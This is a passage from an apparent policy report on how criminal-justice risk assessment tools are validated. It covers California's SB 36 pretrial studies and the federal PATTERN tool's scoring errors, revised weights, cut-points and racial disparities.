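Phelan's planned order would have given the service a stronger reason to act, because the service would have lost the use of the tools for Indigenous prisoners until research supported them. The prisons might have had little trouble without the tools, since Larry Motiuk, the service's former head of research, seemed to suggest at trial that administrators could manage.

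## California: compulsory validation of pretrial tools

California law explicitly requires agencies to test pretrial risk tools, whereas Canada's Supreme Court found a duty to test risk tools in a general law about accurate records. Senate Bill 36, which passed in October 2019, requires any public agency that scores people before trial to test its tool for accuracy and bias and to publish the results. It stayed in force after November 2020, when voters rejected Senate Bill 10, a 2018 law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment.

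### Five duties and no pass mark

The California Legislature imposed these duties:

1. Each agency must validate its tool by a set date and at least every three years after that. It must use its own latest data or, if it has none, data from a similar county in California.
2. Each agency must publish the tool's factors, the points for each one, the scoring instructions and every validation study. It may not choose a tool that would prevent this.
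3. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, must keep a list of the agencies that have done both.
4. The Council must publish a yearly report on releases, missed court dates and new charges, with breakdowns by race, gender, offense and ZIP code. It must also report how often judges depart from a tool's recommendation.
5. By July 2022, the Council had to recommend ways to reduce bias in pretrial decisions. It published its recommendations in January 2023.

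The bill's text gives January 1, 2021 as the first validation deadline, but the Council and the county studies give July 1, 2021. The text contains no penalty for missing the deadline.

The law defines validation as measuring how accurately a tool predicts missed court dates and new offenses, and measuring any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. It doesn't require a minimum accuracy or limit how biased a tool can be. An agency whose tool ranked people no better than chance would comply if it measured the tool's accuracy and bias and posted the study.

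An earlier draft had a stricter definition of validation, which included the words "minimize disparate impact" and covered age, economic circumstances and disability as well as race and gender, according to a marked-up version from the California Legislature. The draft would also have required validation every six months. Idaho's legislators weakened their bill in much the same way, though California's original wording would have been easier to satisfy than Idaho's "free of bias," because a county can reduce a disparity that it cannot eliminate.

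Civil rights groups had already objected to treating validation as enough. In *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, which addressed the court rules for Senate Bill 10, Koepke called validation a necessary but not sufficient condition for using a tool.

### Which counties use what, and what they reported

All 58 of the state's trial courts now use a tool, according to an April 2025 report by the Judicial Council of California. Thirty-six use the PSA or are moving to it, 11 use a version of Virginia's tool, 10 use one from Ohio, and one uses a revised version of the California Pretrial Assessment (CAPA). Pretrial programs sent the courts 172,456 assessment reports in a year.

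It is unclear how many agencies met the deadline, because the Judicial Council of California's web page on its work under the law does not mention the list of agencies that have complied. Some clearly did. Yolo County validated the Ohio tool in 2021 and found no significant differences in risk levels by gender, race, ethnicity or offense. Two counties tested the PSA again well before three years had passed, as reported in Sacramento County Probation's *Sacramento PSA Validation* (2022) and Sonoma County's *Sonoma PSA Validation* (2023).

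Fresno County's website offers a Judicial Council of California study of four tools in counties with populations from under 10,000 to over 10 million. The data came from counties in the state's pretrial pilot program. Fresno was not one of them, so the study is probably not very informative about Fresno. Data from such a varied group of counties does not seem to count as data from "a similar jurisdiction," though Fresno may also have run its own test.

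The yearly outcome reports have larger gaps. The reporting duty applies only where the state provides enough money to meet it, so the Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2023) covers only the 17 counties in the pilot program, for which the state budgeted $75 million. The other 41 counties submit summary figures separately.

The next edition, the Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024), draws on 1.4 million jail bookings from October 2019 to December 2023. Four of the 17 counties had stopped sending case-by-case records because their computer systems could not produce them, and Los Angeles had paused in January 2023 during an upgrade. Neither edition includes the ZIP code breakdown, because 76% of cases lacked a ZIP code in the first and 66% in the second. The law calls for each tool's accuracy by race, gender and offense, but the Council gives appearance and rearrest rates and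 refers readers to the validation studies.

### Results in three counties

Three of the validation studies cover large counties and test for bias. All of them follow only people whom judges or jail staff released.

| | San Francisco | Los Angeles | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | PSA | PSA | CAPA |
| People studied | 9,881 cases, booked 2016–2019 | Cases opened and closed March–December 2020 | 3,953 people, assessed in late 2018 |
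| AUC, missing court | 0.63 | 0.64–0.70 | 0.64 |
| AUC, new arrest | 0.62 | 0.71 or higher | 0.70 |
| AUC, new violent arrest | 0.66 | 0.55–0.63 | Not tested |

*Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021) found that the tool ranked risk less accurately among Black people than among white people. The AUC for a new arrest was 0.59 for Black people and 0.63 for white people, and for a new violent arrest it was 0.62 and 0.70. The same score also corresponded to different outcome rates by race and gender. Among people with a score of 4 for missing court, 51% of Black people and 68% of white people missed at least one hearing. Among people with a new-arrest score of 2, 50% of men and 44% of women had a new arrest.

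Los Angeles County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) found the opposite of San Francisco's pattern for missed court dates. White people with middle scores missed court less often than Black or Hispanic people with the same scores. Black people with middle and high scores had fewer new arrests than white or Hispanic people with the same scores. The two counties used the same factors and weights, so a statewide adjustment by race that fixed San Francisco's scores for missed court dates could have made those in Los Angeles worse. This is a good argument for testing each county separately.

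The Los Angeles figures need caution, though. Researchers could use only cases that began and ended within nine months during the pandemic, and 7.1% of the people in those cases missed court. Another 2021 study of the PSA in Los Angeles, cited by Skog and Lacoe, found that only 46% of people appeared in court. The two studies must have counted very different cases or events.

Northpointe, the vendor of San Diego's pretrial tool, also validated it. Its *California Pretrial Assessment (CAPA) Validation Study* (2020) found no statistically significant differences in AUC between ethnic groups. The tool predicted missed court dates better for women (AUC 0.70) than for men (0.62). Among people labeled high-risk, 29% of women and 29% of men had a new arrest. Northpointe seems to have chosen the final questions and measured their accuracy on the same group of people, which tends to make a tool look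 more accurate than it will be for new people.

Publication also lets readers catch mistakes in the studies themselves. Skog and Lacoe write that Black people whom the PSA flagged for violence were more likely than flagged white people to avoid a violent arrest. Their own chart shows that 64% of flagged people in both groups avoided one. The gap is among people without a flag, where 80% of Black people and 87% of white people avoided one. Skog and Lacoe appear to have misread a regression term that measures how the racial gap differs between flagged and unflagged people. Anyone who acted on their sentence alone would have corrected the wrong scores.

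### What counted as a pass

The law sets no threshold, so the researchers in San Francisco and Los Angeles used one from a 2013 review of risk tools. The review rates an AUC of 0.55 to 0.63 as fair, 0.64 to 0.70 as good, and anything higher as excellent. A tool only slightly better than guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, can therefore be rated fair. Skog and Lacoe concluded that San Francisco's results met the minimum that researchers typically require.

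Northpointe cites the same scale but adds that more conventional standards in criminal justice start at 0.65 for "acceptable" and 0.70 for "good." By those standards, San Francisco's scores for missing court and for new arrests and San Diego's score for missing court are below acceptable, but a county can choose which scale to use after it sees its scores.

The AUC also depends on which score is tested. San Francisco's 0.66 for violence is for the detailed scale behind the PSA, but judges see only whether the person has a violence flag, which has an AUC of 0.57.

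None of these labels shows whether a score matches the risk its developers advertised. In the national data behind the PSA, 10% of people with the lowest score for missing court missed a hearing, as did 35% of people with a score of 5. In San Francisco, 34% of people with the lowest score missed at least one hearing. A judge there who relied on the national figures would have thought a typical person with the lowest score was about a third as likely to miss court as they were.

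Part of that gap comes from measurement, because Skog and Lacoe had to count some warrants that courts later withdrew. San Francisco also releases more people than most places, including some whom other counties would detain. The AUC doesn't measure the gap, whatever its cause.

The PSA adds one point to the missed-court score for a pending charge, as it would for someone in Dana's position. But Skog and Lacoe found that, after accounting for the other three factors, people in San Francisco with a pending charge were no more likely to miss court than people without one.

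### Whether a result changed a tool

San Francisco came closest. Skog and Lacoe advised local officials to review the scales with Arnold Ventures, the PSA's developer, and to look for changes that would reduce the differences by race and sex. After seeing early results, the San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project (SF Pretrial), the nonprofit that scores people for the sheriff, asked Arnold Ventures to help it make changes. It is unclear whether any were made. In NAPSA's list of 17 studies, San Francisco's is the only one with an unqualified "Yes" in both columns for bias and disparities.

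The law requires counties to test their tools, but a county that adopts a national tool doesn't control the tool's weights. Skog and Lacoe warned that changing the scales without the developer might invalidate the tool. San Francisco did control the grid that turns scores into recommendations. Before the study, in 2017 and 2019, the city added charges to the grid that automatically trigger a "release not recommended" result. The grid still contained that option in 2021, although Arnold Ventures had stopped offering it.

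Riverside County's experience suggests that a county with a more flexible tool can act on a validation without a mandate. *Riverside Pretrial Assistance to California* (Crime and Justice Institute, 2017), published two years before Senate Bill 36, reports on a test of Virginia's tool in the county and covers modified risk levels, a revised tool and how to put it into use.

Several pilot counties replaced their tools. Sonoma and Tuolumne moved from local tools to the PSA, Alameda from a version of Virginia's tool, and Nevada and Sierra from Ohio's. The Council does not attribute any of these moves to a validation result. Sonoma's second PSA validation uses data from July 2020 onward, so the county had switched at least a year before the first deadline. Counties that chose the PSA told the Council that it needs no interview and saves staff time.

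State funding also explains much of the spread of open tools. The 2019 budget act that funded the pilot set a goal of expanding the use of tools whose factors, weights and studies are public. Since 2022 the state has provided about $70 million a year for pretrial programs in all 58 courts. Counties would have had good reason to adopt an open tool and help test it even without Senate Bill 36.

The disclosure rule more plausibly led to one change, in San Diego. The sheriff there asked Northpointe to replace the county's existing pretrial tool with one that complied with Senate Bills 10 and 36. Northpointe, which had kept COMPAS's weights secret in Wisconsin, built CAPA, published its questions and set its cut-points using San Diego data. It dropped a question about new crimes during an earlier pretrial release, and replaced a lifetime count of missed court dates with a count for the past two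 years. But San Diego began collecting data with CAPA in September 2018, a year before Senate Bill 36 passed, so Senate Bill 10, the bail law that voters later repealed, must have prompted the work.

### How San Francisco used the figures

The San Francisco study got attention mostly for its rearrest figure, which had little to do with the tool. In June 2021, the city's Board of Supervisors approved an $18.7 million contract to extend SF Pretrial's program. The sheriff's office had told the board that more than 90% of the highest-risk people committed no new crimes before trial. Two weeks later, Skog and Lacoe reported that 55% of all released people had a new arrest. Supervisor Catherine Stefani, who had cast the only vote against the contract, called it "a scandal."

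The two figures measured different things. SFist (2021), summarizing the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s coverage, reported that the nonprofit counted only offenses in the city during the three or four months people spent in its programs. The researchers counted arrests anywhere in California until the case ended. About a third of the people they studied had never been under the nonprofit's supervision.

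The television report by Sierra (2021), *55% of alleged criminals released in San Francisco reoffended before trial*, also misstated some results. It said 74% of the city's "most violent offenders" committed new crimes. The 74% is the rearrest rate among people with the highest score for any new arrest, which could be for a minor offense. Among people with the violence flag, 36% had a new violent arrest. The report also said judges released people against the tool's recommendation in nearly 30% of cases, but the study's figure, 27%, covers only cases in which the tool recommended against release. Neither news report mentioned the findings on race and sex.

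Five years later the same dispute contributed to the San Francisco Superior Court's decision to move pretrial services to the Adult Probation Department. In a June 2026 letter, *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026), the court said it had lost confidence in the nonprofit. The sheriff's office reported that 94% of clients had no new charge or violation in 2025. The court counted arrests, as the state pilot's evaluators had, and found none in 69.5% of cases. Its figure is probably too low, because the court had no record of when each person left the program and assumed that everyone stayed until their case ended.

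The letter also describes a rare check on whether staff scored people correctly, which a validation study does not test. The sheriff's staff reviewed 22 of the 8,134 PSAs from 2025 and judged them 98% accurate. The court objected that a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, but that margin applies to a result near 50%, so it exaggerates the uncertainty here. The 98% must be a share of answers rather than forms, since 98% of 22 is not a whole number. If the reviewers checked nine factors on each form, they found about four wrong answers, which could mean mistakes on four of the 22 forms.

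The court complained about transparency but relied on a different statute, Assembly Bill 102, which holds contractors to the same reporting standards as county probation departments. The court did not mention the tool's bias. The reform would change who runs the program but not the PSA's weights.

None of the county studies, Council reports or news coverage describes a defender who used a validation result to contest a client's score. But a lawyer for a Black client with a missed-court score of 4 could have told a San Francisco judge that white people with that score missed court far more often than Black people did.

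### Why release rates can't settle it

The Council's reports contain release rates for the pilot counties, but a rise or fall in those rates can't be attributed to the tools or the law. The records start in October 2019, when the pilot began, so there is no earlier period to compare. The tables also omit the other 41 counties, which were subject to the same law and so couldn't be used to isolate its effect.

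Several policy changes in these years could each have affected the release rate even if the tool stayed the same. In April 2020 the Council set bail at zero for most misdemeanors and lower-level felonies. The order lasted until June, and about half of the pilot counties then kept local versions. Many people were released without an assessment. Some counties recorded these releases under a special code, and others mixed them with ordinary releases. In 2021 the California Supreme Court required judges to consider what a person can afford before setting bail, and in October 2023 Los Angeles replaced cash bail for some offenses.

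Even the direction of a change in a jail's release rate can mislead. Suppose police book 100 people into a county's jail, 60 for misdemeanors and 40 for felonies. The county releases 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, for an overall rate of 70%. The next year, with the same mix of 100 suspects, police cite 40 of the misdemeanor suspects on the street instead of booking them. The county releases 18 of the 20 misdemeanor suspects still booked and 16 of the 40 felony suspects, or 57% of the total booked. The jail's release rate has dropped by 13 points, but 74 of the 100 suspects are now free, and judges have not changed how they decide.

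Rates of missed court dates have a similar problem. By mid-2024, 53 counties were sending hearing reminders, and many had added housing help or drug treatment. If more people come to court, the reminders may be the reason.

Agreement between judges and the tool is no better evidence. San Francisco judges released people early in 70% of the cases where the tool recommended release, and held them in 73% of the cases where it recommended against release. As in Chicago, the criminal records behind the scores could explain the match. A stronger test would compare similar people just above and below a cutoff score, or counties that adopted a tool at different times. Outside researchers could attempt this, since Senate Bill 36 lets the Council share individual records under a research contract with privacy protections.

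## The federal prison tool PATTERN: yearly independent review

California leaves each county to test its own tool and sets no minimum standard for passing. Congress chose a more centralized system for federal prisons. The First Step Act, which became law in December 2018, ordered the Justice Department to build one risk assessment tool for everyone in federal custody, then to review it every year, validate it and publish the results. The first reviewers were outside researchers who received the code and the data, and most of the mistakes they found did not show in the published tables.

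### What a PATTERN level decides

PATTERN stands for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It has two formulas for men and two for women. For each sex, one formula estimates the chance of any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, apart from most traffic offenses, and the other estimates the chance of an arrest for violence. Each formula adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history, disciplinary reports and completed programs, and cut-points turn the total into a minimum, low, medium or high risk level. The Federal Bureau of Prisons gives each person the higher of their two levels.

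The most important cutoff is between low and medium risk. An eligible person earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in programs, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023). People at the minimum and low levels earn 15 days if their risk has not risen over two assessments in a row, a difference of about 120 days over two years. Credits can bring an earlier start to supervised release or an earlier move to a halfway house or home confinement. People at the medium and high levels must petition the warden before they can use their credits, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

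A PATTERN level therefore affects people more directly than a pretrial score does. Judges in Chicago could jail someone with the lowest possible score, but the Bureau of Prisons awards the extra five days by rule. However, many violent, sexual and drug-trafficking convictions disqualify a person from earning credits. Among people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2018, 59% of the men and 89% of the women had no disqualifying conviction.

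The yearly review must include a statistical validation and a check that scores respond to things people can change in prison, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). It must also compare reoffending rates among "similarly classified prisoners" to identify unwarranted disparities between demographic groups. This comparison is a test for differential prediction, so the First Step Act comes close to naming a measure of bias, while California's law directs agencies to measure bias without specifying how.

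### Two factors removed after public comment

Grant Duwe, Zachary Hamilton and Alex Kigerl built the first version under contract in 2019. The act allowed 210 days, and a government shutdown used up some of them. The developers had records of 222,970 people who left federal prison between fiscal years 2009 and 2015. They built the formulas on the earlier releases and tested them on the later ones.

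The developers chose the weights with boosted regression, a machine-learning method that combines many small models and drops factors that don't help the prediction. They then turned each factor's coefficient into points. For example, age had a coefficient of 0.07 in the men's general formula, so each younger age band adds 7 points. The six bands run from 0 points for men over 60 to 35 for men 25 or younger.

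The Justice Department published this version in July 2019, then invited written comments and held two listening sessions with advocates and other members of the public. Critics objected to two factors, age at first arrest and voluntary surrender, because they believed these factors worsened racial disparities. The developers list the first factor as age at first conviction. Voluntary surrender means that the person reported to prison on their own instead of arriving in custody.

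The department removed both. It also added two measures of how long a person had gone without a disciplinary report, so that good behavior would lower the score sooner. The changes barely reduced accuracy. The AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 for the men's general formula and from 0.79 to 0.78 for the women's, and it did not change for violence. Bureau staff began scoring people with the revised tool, version 1.2, in January 2020.

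Publishing the factors helped bring about this change, because the public could not have objected to them without seeing them. The objections were about which facts a fair tool should use, and people could raise them after reading a list.

### Wrong points on the scoring sheet

In August 2020 the National Institute of Justice hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque to do the yearly review. They received the developers' data, processing code and supporting documents. By the fall they had found four places where the published scoring rules did not match the analysis behind them.

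| Formula and item | Published | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Men, violent: time since last serious disciplinary report | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Women, general: time since last serious disciplinary report | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Women, violent: criminal history | 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Men, general: highest score at the minimum level | 10 | 8 |

The first two errors look like a swap between neighboring columns of the same table. The swap gave some men too many points for violence and some women too few for general reoffending. The wrong cut-point put men with 9 or 10 points at the minimum level instead of the low level, which did not affect their credits.

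The criminal history mistake could move a woman out of the lower group. Ruth, an invented prisoner, is 55 and has a high school degree, no drug problem and no disciplinary reports. She has completed no programs. Her criminal history is in the longest category, and her last serious act of violence was 12 years ago. She gets 0 points for every item not shown in this table.

| Fact about Ruth (invented) | General formula | Violent formula, correct | Violent formula, as published |
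|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 51 to 60 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Criminal history of 13 points or more | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Serious violence 10 to 15 years ago | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| High school degree | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| No drug treatment needed | −12 | −3 | −3 |
| Total | 31 | 10 | 20 |
| Level | Low (6 to 31) | Low (3 to 19) | Medium (20 to 25) |

With the correct points, Ruth is low risk on both formulas. With the published points, she is medium risk for violence, and because the bureau uses the higher level, she is medium overall. She therefore earns 10 days of credit a month instead of 15 and needs the warden's approval to use the credit.

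Ruth is worse off than Dana. Dana's lawyer could find the typing error by comparing the software with the published manual, but in Ruth's case the published table was itself wrong. A lawyer who recalculated her score from it would get 20, the same as the prison, and drop the matter.

Ruth's case is also unusual. Her criminal history gives her 40 points on the general formula, and most women with the same record would be at the medium level. She stays at low only because her age, schooling and lack of a drug problem bring her score down to exactly 31. The rarity of cases like hers helps explain why the mistakes on the scoring sheet changed relatively few people's levels. The bureau said it would reassess 1,745 people, about 1.3% of those in custody, by the end of February 2021.

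### Wrong data behind the weights

The consultants also found mistakes in how the developers had prepared the data, and these affected far more people. The developers had measured each person's age on the day of release, but staff score age on the day of the assessment. Eleven other items had the same problem. The item for completed programs counted people who had taken part without finishing. The item for work programs counted every day in the prison factories as another completed program. People who finished both residential and outpatient drug treatment got credit only for the outpatient course.

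A mistake in one variable can distort the weights of the others, because a regression estimates all the weights together. If the data overstate how many people completed a program, completion will look less predictive than it is, and factors correlated with it may get some of the weight it should have had. The consultants therefore corrected the variables and reran the developers' method, which changed the weights for 37 of the 60 combinations of item and formula.

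They then used both sets of weights to score all 130,669 people in custody on November 28, 2020. The bureau's research office did the same calculation separately and got the same results. The risk level changed for 10.9% of men and 9.8% of women. For 4.2% of men and 4.5% of women, 5,478 people in total, the change crossed the line between low and medium risk.

The corrections lowered some people's risk levels and raised others'. Among men, 2,793 dropped from medium to low, while 2,337 rose from low to medium or high. Among women, 100 dropped to low and 248 rose to medium. The original errors had therefore helped nearly as many people as they had harmed, and among women they had helped more than they had harmed.

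The bureau did not act on these results right away. The first version of the review, released on January 20, 2021, said the bureau would reassess all 14,170 people whose level had changed. A revised version cut the number to the 1,745 affected by the scoring sheet, explaining that nobody had yet recommended the new weights to the Attorney General, who had to approve them. More than 12,000 people therefore kept levels that the consultants had calculated to be wrong.

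The National Institute of Justice noted that the mistakes had not affected credits so far, because the pandemic had shut down most prison programs. But the bureau had used PATTERN levels as one of several factors when it chose people for home confinement during the pandemic. Some people may have stayed in prison, or gone home, partly because of a wrong level, and the review includes no estimate of how many.

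### Mistakes by hand, and two official accounts

A third problem was that staff made mistakes when they filled in the forms by hand. The bureau's research office wrote a program that calculated each person's level from prison records, and compared the results with the levels staff had entered. More than 20% did not match, which the consultants confirmed. Staff had entered only the final level into the computer, so the researchers had to pull a sample of paper files to see what had gone wrong. Items that required counting, such as disciplinary reports and completed programs, caused the most trouble.

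| Source of the mistake | Share of people in custody with a different level | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong points and cut-point on the scoring sheet | About 1.3% | Corrected sheet, early 2021 |
| Wrongly defined data behind the weights, together with the sheet | About 10.8% | Version 1.3, spring 2022 |
| Staff scoring by hand | More than 20% | Automatic scoring, August 2021 |

The most common mistake was also the simplest. It was in thousands of individual forms, so neither publishing the formula nor inspecting the developers' code would have exposed it. Someone with access to prison records had to recalculate the scores to find it.

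The official reviews disagree about whether the bureau scored people correctly. In January 2021, the National Institute of Justice wrote that PATTERN "contained slight coding errors" as the bureau was using it. Eleven months later, it wrote that the coding problems had affected only the developers' analysis and that the bureau had scored the items correctly "all along." The later statement is fair about how the items were defined. For instance, staff were supposed to count completed programs, while the developers had counted participation. But a footnote in the later review lists four corrections to the bureau's manual and scoring sheets, and the next page reports the 20% mismatch, so many people did not get the score that the approved tool would have given them.

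Since August 2021, software has pulled the facts from prison records and calculated the score. The bureau replaced the hand-calculated scores as people came up for their regular reviews, rather than all at once.

### Version 1.3

The consultants rebuilt the formulas in 2021 with the bureau's researchers, using corrected data on 150,592 people. A man who completes 11 or more programs now loses 12 points on the general formula instead of 8, perhaps because the old data had mixed people who finished programs with people who only started them. But the deduction for residential drug treatment fell from 6 points to 4.

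The rebuilt tool ranked people about as well as the flawed one. Its AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.79 on scores from just before release, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 for version 1.2. More than half of version 1.2's weights were wrong, but its AUC was still respectable, so it would have passed if the act had required only that figure.

Although the AUCs are reassuring, only about 20% to 30% of people the violent formulas rated medium or high risk had a new arrest for violence within three years. A person can therefore lose five days of credit a month because of a prediction that is usually wrong.

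The consultants set the new cut-points so that each risk level would hold about the same share of people as before. On the general formula, this put 14% of men in the data at minimum risk, 27% at low, 20% at medium and 39% at high. The National Institute of Justice acknowledges in a footnote that the department seems to have based earlier cut-points on these shares too, although it had presented those cut-points as multiples of the average reoffending rate. Setting the cut-points meant deciding how many people should qualify for extra credits. The Attorney General was free to change them and soon did so.

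### The same score, different reoffending rates

In January 2020 the Justice Department described PATTERN as racially neutral because its AUCs were similar across racial groups. But a group's AUC measures only how well the tool ranks people within that group, so it cannot detect a formula that gives everyone in one group too many points. In 2021 the consultants ran the comparison the act describes, checking whether people from different racial groups with the same score reoffended at the same rate.

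The reviewers compared Black, Hispanic, Native American and Asian people with white people on each of the four formulas, in three groups of releases, for 48 tests in total. Twenty-eight showed a statistically significant difference: the formula overestimated the group's risk relative to white people in 16 and underestimated it in 12. With tens of thousands of people, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so the size of the gaps matters more than how many were significant. This table shows how much more (+) or less (−) often people in each group reoffended than white people with the same general score, in percentage points. It also includes the results of the two later reviews.

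| Fiscal year of release | Black men | Hispanic men | Native American men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | −0.5 (not significant) | −2.1 | +13.7 | −5.8 |
| 2016 | −2.1 | −3.6 | +15.3 | −7.1 |
| 2017 | −3.0 | −3.2 | +14.1 | −6.4 |
| 2018 | −5.0 | −6.0 | +11.4 | −6.9 |
| 2019 | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 | −7.9 |

These are averages over all scores, and the gaps are wider near the cutoff for credits. Among women released in 2014 and 2015 with a general score of 35, the lowest medium score in version 1.3, about 54% of white women reoffended, compared with about 44% of Black and Hispanic women. The consultants calculated that subtracting 6.1 points from every Black woman's score, about the reduction a woman gets for a high school degree, would bring Black women's predicted risk into line with white women's.

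The violent formula for men has the opposite error. It underestimates risk for Black men, who were arrested for violence 4 to 5 percentage points more often than white men with the same score.

Adding or subtracting points by race would be simple, but the consultants warned that using race in the formula raises constitutional equal protection concerns. They also tried repeatedly lowering the weight of whichever item contributed most to the gap. This narrowed some gaps, but it could not work for five groups at once when the tool overestimates risk for some and underestimates it for others. The Native American figures may partly reflect missing records, because tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest data to the national system until recently.

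Version 1.3 did not cause the disparities, which had been there from the start but only showed up with a better test. When the consultants ran the same tests on the data behind version 1.2, they found much the same pattern.

### Moving the line in April 2022

In April 2022 the Attorney General adopted version 1.3 and raised the cut-points between low and medium risk on the general formulas. The highest score that counted as low risk rose from 32 to 39 for men and from 34 to 38 for women. A man with 36 points was now low risk, but would have been medium under the consultants' proposal. The stated aims were to let more people earn the extra credits, reduce racial disparities and protect public safety.

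The department estimated that the change would narrow the disparities for every group on both general formulas, except that the ratio between white and Hispanic women would stay the same. The institute's published counts give a rough idea of the size of the effect. They cover different people before and after the change, but the men in the later group had slightly higher scores on average, so the drop doesn't come from a lower-risk group.

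| Men at medium or high on the general formula | Released 2014–2015, old cut-points | Released 2018, new cut-points |
|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 38% |
| Black | 71% | 60% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 39% |
| Native American | 78% | 66% |
| Asian | 32% | 23% |

The gap between Black and white men shrank from 28 percentage points to 22. But the reoffending rate in the lower group rose, partly because the people who moved into it had higher scores than those already there. Among men released in 2017, 23% of those in the lower group under the old line reoffended within three years. Among men released in 2018, 29% of those in the lower group under the new line did, though part of the rise reflects a slightly higher reoffending rate that year.

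Moving the cutoff did not change the scores. A Black woman and a white woman with 36 points still had different chances of reoffending, but both were now in the lower-risk group. The same mismatch now affects women with scores on either side of 39.

### Disparities that outlasted the reviews

In 2022 the institute consulted eight experts, most of them academics, on how to improve the tool, and the Justice Department held two more sessions with advocates, defense lawyers and researchers. Participants suggested counting new convictions instead of new arrests, giving old offenses less weight, and reconsidering whether the tool needs several measures of prison discipline.

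The suggestion about convictions best addresses the underlying problem, because arrests depend partly on policing, as they did in the COMPAS data from Florida. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect reconviction data. In its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the National Institute of Justice could not say when the data would be ready.

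The overestimates for Black men and women kept growing, as the table above shows. The institute suggested that changes in arrest rates over time may be part of the reason, but said they cannot fully explain the gap among Black women, which already existed in the data the developers used. In January 2026 GAO still listed version 1.3 as the latest version.

Two reviews have also reported a smaller error. In 2023 the consultants reported that the bureau's software treats people on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes as enrolled, although they counted as not enrolled in the data used to set the weights. The error lowers a man's score by 1 point and a woman's general score by 3. It would have affected 9.7% of men and 7.2% of women released in 2018. The National Institute of Justice reported the same discrepancy in August 2024. The bureau's approach is defensible, because nobody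 should get a higher risk score for a shortage of classes, but the developers should then have counted the waiting list the same way. Someone should have resolved the discrepancy in the 17 months between the two reviews.

All the validations so far have tested PATTERN's formula, but not the risk levels that Bureau staff gave people by hand in 2020 and 2021, when more than a fifth were wrong. Staff started using PATTERN in January 2020, and the most recent review covers people who left prison by September 2019, so the consultants used old records to calculate what those people's scores would have been.

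### Publication or access to the code?

Publication let the public object to two factors, but the mistakes in the points and the data were found because Hester and Labrecque had the code. The act had set up an Independent Review Committee of at least six specialists, which questioned the developers at length before January 2020 and recommended changes. The developers adopted most of the changes, but the committee did not catch the wrong points or the wrong definitions.

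Readers can still catch arithmetic mistakes in the published tables. In the institute's corrected points for version 1.2, the highest possible scores on three formulas match the printed ranges. On the fourth, the women's violent formula, the points add up to 43, but the printed range stops at 33. This error is harmless because every score above 25 counts as high. The 2022 review, published in March 2023, lists 5,587 men where the percentages and the total require 15,587. But checking the arithmetic would not have revealed that the developers had measured age on the wrong date.

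The First Step Act deserves much of the credit for the corrections because it required the review that found the mistakes. The Act assigned the review to the Attorney General and did not require outside reviewers. The Justice Department chose to hire independent consultants because the tool was so complex, but a less willing department could have given the work to its own staff.

The consultants also became less independent over time. In 2020, Hester and Labrecque reviewed version 1.2, which other people had built. In 2021 they helped rebuild the tool as version 1.3, and they have tested that version in every review since. They have reported its racial disparities frankly and found the problem with the waiting list, but new reviewers might notice things they have missed.

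The effect on prison time is harder to establish, because the reviews measure risk levels and rearrests, not days in prison. PATTERN changed more than most of the tools in this report. The department corrected its points, weights and scoring method, and then changed the cutoff used to decide credits. A man who moved from medium to low risk in 2022 could earn credits faster and use them without the warden's approval, so some people probably left prison sooner. How much sooner depends on how the bureau handled assessments and credits. GAO found that the bureau generally applied all the credits people had earned toward supervised release, but did not do the same for credits toward a halfway house or home confinement. It also found that the bureau completed the first risk assessment on time for only about 75% of the 57,902 people who arrived between June 2022 and March 2024.

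### The duty that expired

Besides the yearly review of PATTERN, the act required the Attorney General to report to Congress every year on how the whole law was working. This reporting requirement expired in 2025. In January 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider extending it, warning that without the reports, legislators may lack information needed for decisions about the act.

The requirement ended just as results such as reoffending rates were becoming available. The Justice Department had never covered everything the reports were supposed to include, partly because too little time had passed to measure those results. The department had also used the reports to share information about PATTERN that mattered to prisoners. In its April 2022 report, it explained the new cut-points and published its estimates of their effect by race.

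The duty to review the tool is separate from the Attorney General's duty to report, but documents from the National Institute of Justice make the two easy to confuse. The 2020 review cites section 3631 of the federal criminal code as the source of the review duty, while the 2021 review cites section 3634, which governs that report. The passage the institute quotes from section 3631 requires a review "on an annual basis" and gives no end date, so the review duty appears to remain in force.

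The gaps between the yearly reviews have grown. The first two came out 11 months apart, in January and December 2021. The third followed after 15 months and the fourth after another 17, in August 2024. It is unclear whether a fifth has appeared. A review of people released in 2020 or later could be the first to test the risk levels that prisoners actually received.

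## Pennsylvania, Virginia and Kentucky: open tools and how judges used them

The Bureau of Prisons applies PATTERN levels by rule, but judges can ignore a risk score. The more often they ignore scores, the less a defendant gains when somebody finds a mistake in one. Researchers have studied how much judges in Pennsylvania, Virginia and Kentucky relied on tools that no vendor kept secret.

### Ten years of drafting in Pennsylvania

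In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's Commission on Sentencing, which writes guidelines for judges, to adopt a risk assessment tool for sentencing. Under the law, Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* (2010), the tool may help judges weigh the risk that someone will reoffend. Lawmakers hoped to slow prison population growth by finding people who could safely receive another kind of sentence, according to Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019).

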